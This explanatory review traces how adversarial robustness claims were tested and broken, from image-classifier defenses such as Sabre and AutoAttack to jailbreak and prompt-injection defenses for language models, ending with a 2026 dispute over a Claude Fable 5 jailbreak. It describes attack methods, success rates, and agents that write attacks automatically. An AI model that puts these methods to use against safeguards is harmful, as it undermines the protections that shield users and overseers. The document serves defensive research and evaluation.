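The attack cut the robust accuracy of the adversarially trained k-Winners-Take-All model from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, and that of the version without adversarial training from 13.1% to 0%. Adversarial training alone achieves nearly 50% at this perturbation budget, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made the model much less robust.

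### AutoAttack and RobustBench

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) called the 2019 guidelines "seminal" but found that even researchers who tried to follow them could get a badly wrong robustness figure. Croce and Hein thought the field needed a procedure that worked without tuning for each new defense.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that the earlier ones failed to get misclassified. The first two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. They start with steps of twice the perturbation budget and halve them if fewer than three quarters of recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving. The third attack looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, and the fourth, Square Attack, searches at random without using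 gradients.

One of the PGD versions also uses a new loss. Defensive distillation had defeated older attacks by making the network's scores very large, so Croce and Hein chose a loss that doesn't depend on their scale. In its basic form, for an image that the model still classifies correctly, it is

−(z₁ − z₂) / (z₁ − z₃)

where z₁, z₂ and z₃ are the three highest scores. Scores of 10, 7 and 4 give −0.5, and so do scores of 1,000, 700 and 400.

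Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. They measured lower robust accuracy than the papers had reported in all but two cases, and for 13 models the drop was more than ten percentage points.

The RobustBench leaderboard (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) uses AutoAttack as its standard test. The team runs the test on submitted models itself and also lists any lower score that someone else obtains with another attack. It excludes defenses with zero gradients, randomness or an optimization loop, because no standard attack is reliable against these defenses. The exclusions closely match the three types of obfuscated gradients that Athalye and colleagues had described.

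AutoAttack also checks for one of the old warning signs. If Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points after the gradient-based attacks have finished, AutoAttack warns that its result may be unreliable. A k-Winners-Take-All model with a reported robust accuracy of 52.4% prompted this check. AutoAttack measured 18.50%, and restarting Square Attack 30 times lowered this to 7.40%, still well above the 0.16% that Tramèr and colleagues reached on the version they tested.

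AutoAttack can expose a bad defense without measuring exactly how bad it is. Tramèr and colleagues attacked four of the defenses that Croce and Hein tested with AutoAttack, and they completely broke two that AutoAttack only partly broke. AutoAttack also can't directly test many defenses that detect and reject suspicious inputs. Croce and Hein offered it as a minimum test for new defenses and didn't claim it was the ultimate attack.

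### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, developed a way to test the attack itself. They alter the defended model so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then check whether the attack finds it. For each image, the test works as follows:

1. Keep the whole network except its last layer.
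2. Sample many slightly altered copies of the image well inside the perturbation budget, and at least one at its edge.
3. Train a new last layer to put the original and the inner copies in one class and the edge copies in another. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new model. Every edge copy is an adversarial example within the budget, so a good attack should find one.
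5. Try a similar number of random changes. If they work nearly as often as the attack, the test was too easy.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested the original evaluations of thirteen published defenses. To pass, an evaluation's attack had to succeed on at least 95% of images, and eleven of the thirteen evaluations failed.

Nobody had previously broken two of those eleven defenses. Against one of them, the original attack found the planted examples only 4% of the time. Zimmermann and colleagues looked at the code and found that some of the network's internal statistics kept changing during the attack. After they froze these statistics and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack found every planted example, and the defense's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defense used a detector, which the original attack did not try to evade. A new attack aimed at both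 the classifier and the detector cut robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations still passed the test. In one, the code made the attack move each image away from the model's predicted label instead of the correct label, so when the model was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected its mistake. The test couldn't detect this because the test's altered model always classifies the original image correctly. In the other, the planted examples were too easy to find, and random changes found them more than 75% of the time.

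Passing the test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for trusting an evaluation. An evaluation that fails deserves no confidence, but the defense could still be good. All thirteen defenses turned out to be breakable, so these results don't show how often the test would reject a sound evaluation of a robust model. Four of the later attacks also failed the test, even though they had broken the defenses.

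### Sabre

In a 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini showed a recording of himself breaking a defense from that year's IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference. The model classified 92% of unaltered images correctly. When he ran the authors' own attack, accuracy rose to 100% on the subset he tested. He then changed one character so that the attack stepped in the opposite direction, and accuracy fell to about 5%.

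Carlini didn't name the defense in the talk, but the details match Sabre, which filters its input before classifying it. *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) describes the same break, with a final accuracy of 4%. The one-character change, a minus sign in front of the attack's step size, broke the fourth release of Sabre's code after Carlini had broken the first three.

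The first release was differentiable, but its authors had tested it with the backward approximation from 2018, which replaced useful gradients with worse ones. Carlini removed the approximation, and CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 0%. The second release rounded pixel values with a supposedly differentiable function whose slope pointed the wrong way almost everywhere. The third rounded each pixel to one of eight levels, which reduced the gradient to zero and made the model look 90% robust. Carlini switched off the rounding during the attack and again got 0%. The fourth release dropped the rounding. The authors had told him that it was a necessary part of the defense, but now said that the version without it matched their original experiments.

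Reviewers could have spotted the problem without running any code. The published results for a speech dataset show 83.57% accuracy with no attack, 91.21% under a one-step attack and 95.68% under twenty steps of PGD. True robust accuracy can't be higher than clean accuracy, because an attacker can leave the input unchanged. The 2019 guide also recommends checking that more steps make an attack stronger, which would have exposed the fault in the same results. The Sabre paper also reports about 92.66% accuracy at a budget of 0.5, which is enough to turn every picture solid grey.

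Sabre's authors replied that their filter removes more noise from noisier inputs, so attacked samples may well be easier to classify. That could explain the numbers, but the evaluation would still be inadequate, because an attack that makes samples easier to classify doesn't measure the worst case. They also said that they had interpreted "adaptive attacks" as choosing the best of several existing attacks for each sample, and had left attacks designed against Sabre for future work. By this definition, AutoAttack counted as adaptive. So even in 2024, a paper could claim robustness to adaptive attacks and pass review at a leading conference without testing one in the usual sense.

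### Slow progress on CIFAR-10

On RobustBench, the best robust accuracy for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8 brightness levels was 66.56% in 2021. A copy of the leaderboard on Carlini's website lists a 2023 model first, with 71.07%. By July 2026 the best score had risen to 75.28%, according to *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026).

In his 2024 talk, Carlini called this a plateau. Progress up to 2020 had looked roughly linear, and he thought the best models would have reached about 90% by 2024 if it had continued. "Plateau" is a little strong for a gain of nearly nine points since 2021, but progress has been slow and difficult. The 2023 leader trained on 50 million extra synthetic images, more than 800 times as many images as CIFAR-10 contains. None of the 98 models in Bunzel's comparison dates from after 2024, but this may partly reflect fewer submissions, so it doesn't prove that nobody has done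 better.

Robust models are also still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The current leading robust model classifies 93.6% of these images correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier, so it makes about thirteen times as many mistakes. Bunzel found an average gap of 7.6 percentage points between robust models and ordinary ones with the same or a similar architecture.

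Carlini suggested that researchers may have made the problem too hard by assuming an attacker who has complete access to the model and can change any pixel. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate*, blame poor evaluations for some of the slow progress. Both explanations may be right. Researchers waste effort on defenses that don't work when evaluations are poor, but the top models on RobustBench were evaluated with a fairly strong standard test and still fail on about a quarter of the images.

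### Can a machine write the attack?

Tramèr and colleagues wrote in 2020 that adaptive attacks can't be automated. At the time, automation meant a fixed program such as AutoAttack. According to *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), the best adaptive attack on an image defense usually involved a person writing and running code. Language models can now write code, which raises the question of whether they can do this work instead.

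Language models can already help people read a paper critically. Carlini gave GPT-4 the 2019 checklist and images from the Sabre paper, and it identified both the rise in accuracy under attack and the impossible result at a perturbation budget of 0.5. However, he had directed it to particular paragraphs and figures, so it didn't have to find the suspicious results itself.

Breaking a defense is harder. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents a description of each defense and its code, and asked them to produce adversarial images. To find real defenses, they searched almost all of the 612,495 papers posted to a preprint server over ten years and found 211 suitable papers with code. They could run the code for only 46 of these, which gave them 51 implementations. They added 24 defenses written as exercises for a Google self-study course, with short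 code that is easy to analyse.

In this first version of the study, the best agent broke 21% of the real defenses. When Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) presented *AutoAdvExBench* at ICML later that year, their strongest ensemble of agents broke 37% of the real defenses and 87% of the exercises. The language model Claude Opus 4 by itself broke 30% of the real defenses and 79% of the exercises. An older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, broke almost as many of the exercises (75%) but only 13% of the real defenses, so messy research code was clearly a large part of the difficulty.

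The benchmark is an imperfect measure of skill at adaptive attacks. Agents can break some of the defenses with standard gradient-free methods, without working out how they work. Some of the defenses also have published breaks that a model may have seen in training, although giving agents the relevant attack paper didn't help them much. An agent may also be unable to reach 100% because a few of the defenses work reasonably well.

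Even so, the results weaken the 2020 claim. Tramèr and colleagues were right that no fixed attack is enough, but an agent that reads about a defense and writes an attack for it automates much of the work they thought people had to do by hand. The 37% also comes from 2025 models, so it probably doesn't reflect what agents can do in late 2026. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI systems have since designed attack algorithms for language models that outperform the best earlier algorithms.

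## Language models and AI safety research, 2023 to 2026

From about 2023, many researchers who had studied attacks on image classifiers turned to language models. Two kinds of attack concern them most. In a jailbreak, the user tries to make the model do something its developer wants it to refuse, such as explain how to build a bomb. In a prompt injection, someone other than the user hides instructions in an email, web page or document, and a model that reads the text while working for the user may carry them out. This is especially dangerous with agents, models that can use tools, for instance to send messages or move money. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the attacker reaches the stated goal, so a lower figure is better for the defender.

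### Why testing became harder

Carlini gave his 2024 talk, *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, to alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as intended, and he presented his own field as a warning. A model that refuses a harmful question asked plainly can easily look aligned, but it may answer when the question is reworded. Researchers in his field had written over nine thousand papers on the equivalent problem for images and made little progress. He thought alignment researchers had a harder problem and maybe less time to solve it.

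Success is harder to define for an attack on a language model than for one on an image classifier. An attack on a classifier succeeds if the label is wrong, which a program can check. Carlini knew of no mathematical function that equals 1 whenever a model gives instructions for building a bomb and 0 otherwise. Even that function wouldn't be enough for an automated search, which needs a score that changes gradually as it gets closer to success. Researchers therefore use substitutes, such as the probability that the model begins its reply by agreeing. If a search using such a score fails, another wording of the prompt may still work.

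Text is also discrete. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by a similarly small amount, so ordinary gradient descent doesn't apply. When a questioner asked whether this might help defenders, Carlini agreed that it might, since there are far fewer possible texts than images, but he was more worried about evaluation. He could find out in two days whether an image defense worked, but he didn't think anyone knew how to do that for a language model.

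Later work supports his worry about definitions. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2026) note that no definition of harm is valid everywhere. For example, one widely used set of test questions includes some about drugs that are illegal only in certain countries. They suggest testing only on content that most or all developers prohibit, and measuring how hard it is to push a model away from its intended behaviour.

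Beyer and colleagues also show that small technical choices can greatly change an attack's measured success rate. They ran the same gradient-based attack on the same model with several reasonable settings for details such as numerical precision and conversation formatting, and the success rate ranged from 71% to 85%. It fell to 47% when they left out the system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's request. A defense that seemed to cut the success rate from 85% to 71% might therefore have done nothing. Small test sets add more uncertainty. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%.

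Carlini also repeated the 2019 paper's case for adversarial testing where nobody expects an attacker, and applied it to the worry that a model will deceive its user of its own accord. If someone deliberately trying to make the model deceive its user can't do it, the model is unlikely to do so by chance. This argument depends on the tester being good at attacking, though, and Carlini had just explained why that is so difficult with language models. He advised his audience to choose problems they could solve without also having to solve adversarial examples.

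### The Attacker Moves Second

In October 2025, fourteen researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations published *The Attacker Moves Second*. They found that people who proposed defenses for language models mostly tested them poorly, either by reusing a fixed list of old attack prompts or by running a general attack program with little computing power and without adapting it to the defense. The researchers considered this worse than the testing of image defenses a decade earlier.

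They examined twelve defenses. Three add protective instructions to the prompt, three train the model on examples of attacks, four use a separate filter to detect suspicious text, and two rely on a secret that the attacker supposedly doesn't know. Against each defense, the team used whichever kind of search seemed most likely to work:

- **Gradients**, adapted from the attacks on images. The team found these unreliable on text and generally recommends the other three.
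- **Reinforcement learning**, in which a language model writes attacks and learns from how well they do.
- **Evolutionary search**, in which a language model repeatedly rewrites candidate attacks.
- **People.** More than 500 took part in an online competition.

Most of the attacks succeeded over 90% of the time, although most of the papers that introduced the defenses had reported rates near zero. Spotlighting uses markers to set trusted text apart, and prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. A benchmark's fixed attacks succeeded against these two defenses as little as 1% of the time, while evolutionary search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. The attack success rate against MetaSecAlign, which trains a model to resist injected instructions, rose from 2% to 96%. PIGuard, a filter, did better than most defenses, but attacks still succeeded against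 it 71% of the time.

The results for MELON, one of the defenses with a secret, show why a tester should assume that the attacker knows how a defense works. Evolutionary search beat it 76% of the time without knowledge of its design and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

On a selected group of test cases, evolutionary search succeeded in 69% and the human participants in 100%. With images, simple programs had always done better than people. The human figure counts the participants collectively, so one success among hundreds of people was enough, and it doesn't show that a typical person beats the program. It is still the more relevant figure for a defender, who may also face many attackers. Nasr and colleagues therefore ask researchers to try to break their own defenses by hand and to make it easy for others to do the same.

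Some of the tests favored the attacker. For example, when Nasr and colleagues attacked filters, their search program had access to the filter's confidence score, which a real attacker might not have. They accept that filters are useful against unsophisticated attackers. They also checked every successful attack by hand, because the automated judges usually used to identify harmful answers are also models and can make mistakes.

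The study makes many of the same recommendations as the 2019 paper, including adaptive attacks by someone who knows the defense's design. Carlini is an author of both. The study doesn't cite the 2019 paper, but it does cite the 2018 study of ICLR defenses and the 2020 study of thirteen more.

### Two responses in 2026

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment*, cite the 2019 paper as a source for their testing method. They tested seven published prompt injection defenses against fixed and adaptive attacks, and took the highest success rate of each attack type against each defense. On Qwen3-4B, these rates averaged 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones. On a second model, the average was 11.5 percentage points higher for adaptive attacks.

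The two tests used different cases. Because adaptive attacks are resource-intensive, He and colleagues ran them on 40 cases instead of 420, and they picked cases in which the undefended model was already vulnerable. That selection alone could have raised the success rate, but other results in the paper suggest that it explains little of the increase. Averaged over all attacks of each type, the success rate against the undefended Qwen model was 33.3% for fixed attacks and 32.1% for adaptive ones, while the rate against PIGuard rose from 3.33% to 33.8%. If easier cases were the main reason, the rate against the undefended model should have risen too.

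He and colleagues also propose their own defense, RETA, which trains an agent to reason about whether its next action serves the user's request. None of their six adaptive attacks succeeded against it in more than 3 of 40 cases (7.5%). This is a much better test than a fixed list of attacks, but all six are general-purpose programs that revise their text after seeing what the agent does, and none was designed to exploit RETA's particular weaknesses.

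Dhouib, Elliker and colleagues (2026) made a narrower claim in *RAISED*. Their method trains a model to respond to text containing injected instructions as if those instructions were absent. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks, it reduced the success rate of fixed attacks on one model from 39.5% to 1.0%.

They then tried an adaptive attack based on reinforcement learning. Against most combinations of model and defense, the attack never earned any reward, so it had nothing to learn from. They wrote that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and left these runs out of their results. They claimed robustness only to fixed attacks, though they could have reported the failed runs as near-perfect robustness.

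The 2019 paper makes the same distinction between a good defense and a faulty attack, but RAISED doesn't cite it, so this is only a resemblance. By the 2019 checklist, the lack of a working adaptive attack is still a severe flaw. Dhouib and colleagues tried one but considered changing it outside the scope of their work. Their readers can at least tell what they are claiming and which question is still open.

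Both 2026 papers also measure whether a defended agent can still do its job, much as the 2019 paper required people to report accuracy on unaltered images. This matters because an agent that did nothing would have a perfect attack success rate of zero. In the RAISED results, a filter called PromptGuard 2 reduced attack success on the same model from 39.5% to 16.1%, but the share of attacked cases in which the agent completed the user's task also fell, from 64.0% to 42.9%.

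### Should the attacker's costs count?

The measures in the 2019 paper test whether a harmful input exists, however long an attacker needs to find it. Nasr and colleagues also assume an attacker with plenty of computing power, and they don't consider a defense secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it in a day. Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, argue that real attackers have limited budgets. They think defenders should aim to make attacks too expensive to be worthwhile, and that evaluations should report how an attacker's chance of success grows with the computation spent.

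Their unit is the floating-point operation, a single piece of arithmetic on a computer. If a model has N parameters and processes L tokens (words or parts of words), one pass through it takes roughly

C ≈ 2 × N × L

operations. For a model with 8 billion parameters and a text of 250 tokens, that comes to 4 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues add up the cost of every step in an attack, including any second model that helps to write the prompts. They then plot the share of harmful requests that have succeeded against the average computation used so far. One summary figure is the computation needed to reach a 50% success rate.

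This shows differences that are not visible in a single success rate. A gradient-based attack needed 20 times as much computation to reach a 50% success rate against a model with 7 billion parameters as against one from the same family with half a billion. An attack that wraps each request in a ready-made template needed only 2.8 times as much. The formula also shows that the larger model takes about 14 times as much computation to run, so most of the 20-fold increase for the gradient-based attack comes from the model's size rather than from how well it resists each attempt.

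A defense can also make one attack harder and another easier. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared a small model with a version that had received extra safety training. After the training, an attack in which another model refines the prompts succeeded 75% of the time, down from 98%, but a gradient-based attack succeeded 67% of the time, up from 36%. An attacker can choose the easiest method that works, so an estimate of the effort needed to break a defense has to cover several attacks.

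None of these attacks needed much computation. The gradient-based attack took 3 to 10 hours on one graphics processor for 200 requests, or about one to three minutes per request. The other attacks took less than 20 seconds per request. The 2019 paper's objection to defenses that only slow an attacker down seems to apply here too.

The two approaches can be reconciled, because a threat model can include a limit on computation. If a paper claims that no attack using less than X computation succeeds more than 5% of the time, a critic can disprove the claim by finding one that does. But the curves in the 2026 study come from three general attacks with at most ten attempts each, and an attack designed for the particular model might need much less computation. Counting operations also leaves out the time of human attackers, who did best in the 2025 study.

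### Unlearning, open models and Gemini

Researchers have raised the same concerns about methods meant to make AI models safer, such as unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model. Nasr and colleagues cite six studies from 2024 as evidence that unlearning methods keep failing in much the same way as image defenses. In one of these studies, Deeb and Roger ask whether the methods really remove information from a model's weights. Defenses that mask gradients raise a similar doubt. The resemblance that Nasr and colleagues point out doesn't show that the 2019 paper influenced the work on unlearning.

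An attacker can change an open-weight model as well as its input. Anyone can download the weights and train the model further, which may undo its safety training.

*Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) presents a safeguard against this kind of retraining and describes it as the first to withstand its developers' own rigorous tests. Its acknowledgments list five people for discussions, including Xiangyu Qi and Carlini. Four months later, those five and five others published *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, usually known as Qi et al. The connection to the 2019 paper is through Carlini, the only one of the ten who co-wrote both.

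Two later papers on open-weight models, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) and *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026), cite both the safeguard and Qi et al. The second paper's title suggests that attacks are still breaking these defenses.

Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) also draws on the research on images. It cites the paper by Goodfellow and colleagues that introduced the panda picture, and a 2022 study, co-written by Papernot, of defenses that randomly alter their input. Goodfellow and Papernot also co-wrote the 2019 guide.

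### What counts as a jailbreak?

A dispute in June 2026 was about what counts as breaking a safeguard. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes two versions of one model, which the company released on 9 June. Fable 5, for general use, has safeguards that pass some requests, including some about cybersecurity, to a less capable model. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards and was initially available only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems and infrastructure.

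Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to both versions, and Anthropic had to switch them off for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter didn't explain its concern in detail, but the company understood that officials had learned of a way to jailbreak Fable 5.

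Anthropic didn't deny that the technique worked. It said the demonstration it had reviewed found only a few minor software vulnerabilities, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. It also said that nobody had found a "universal jailbreak", which it defined as one that can "very broadly bypass the model's safeguards" and unlock a wide range of cyber capabilities. The US government, the UK AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams had together spent thousands of hours looking for one.

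Whether the safeguards failed depends on the claim. Anthropic claimed that no known method of getting Fable 5 to help with prohibited tasks worked very broadly. A method that unlocked a few simple tasks doesn't contradict that, though one example would have disproved a claim that nobody could get the model to help with any prohibited task. But "very broadly" and "a wide range" are vague, so if a method unlocked three prohibited tasks out of ten, Anthropic and a critic could reasonably disagree about whether it was universal.

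The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June. Poireault (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Amazon researchers had discovered the jailbreak and in one case had obtained a working way to exploit a vulnerability. Anthropic added a new filter, which it said blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also stopped a larger number of harmless coding requests. The 99% figure covers only one known technique and doesn't measure how well the filter withstands an adaptive attack.

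Anthropic also said that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, had tested the new safeguards and called them "extraordinarily strong". Outsiders can't check that judgement without knowing what the testers were allowed to do and what would have counted as a success. Anthropic has since invited security researchers to submit jailbreaks for review. It is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners on a common way to rate how serious a jailbreak is, including a standard definition of "universal jailbreak". That definition will have to specify how many kinds of request a method must unlock and how reliably it must work before anyone can test a claim against it.
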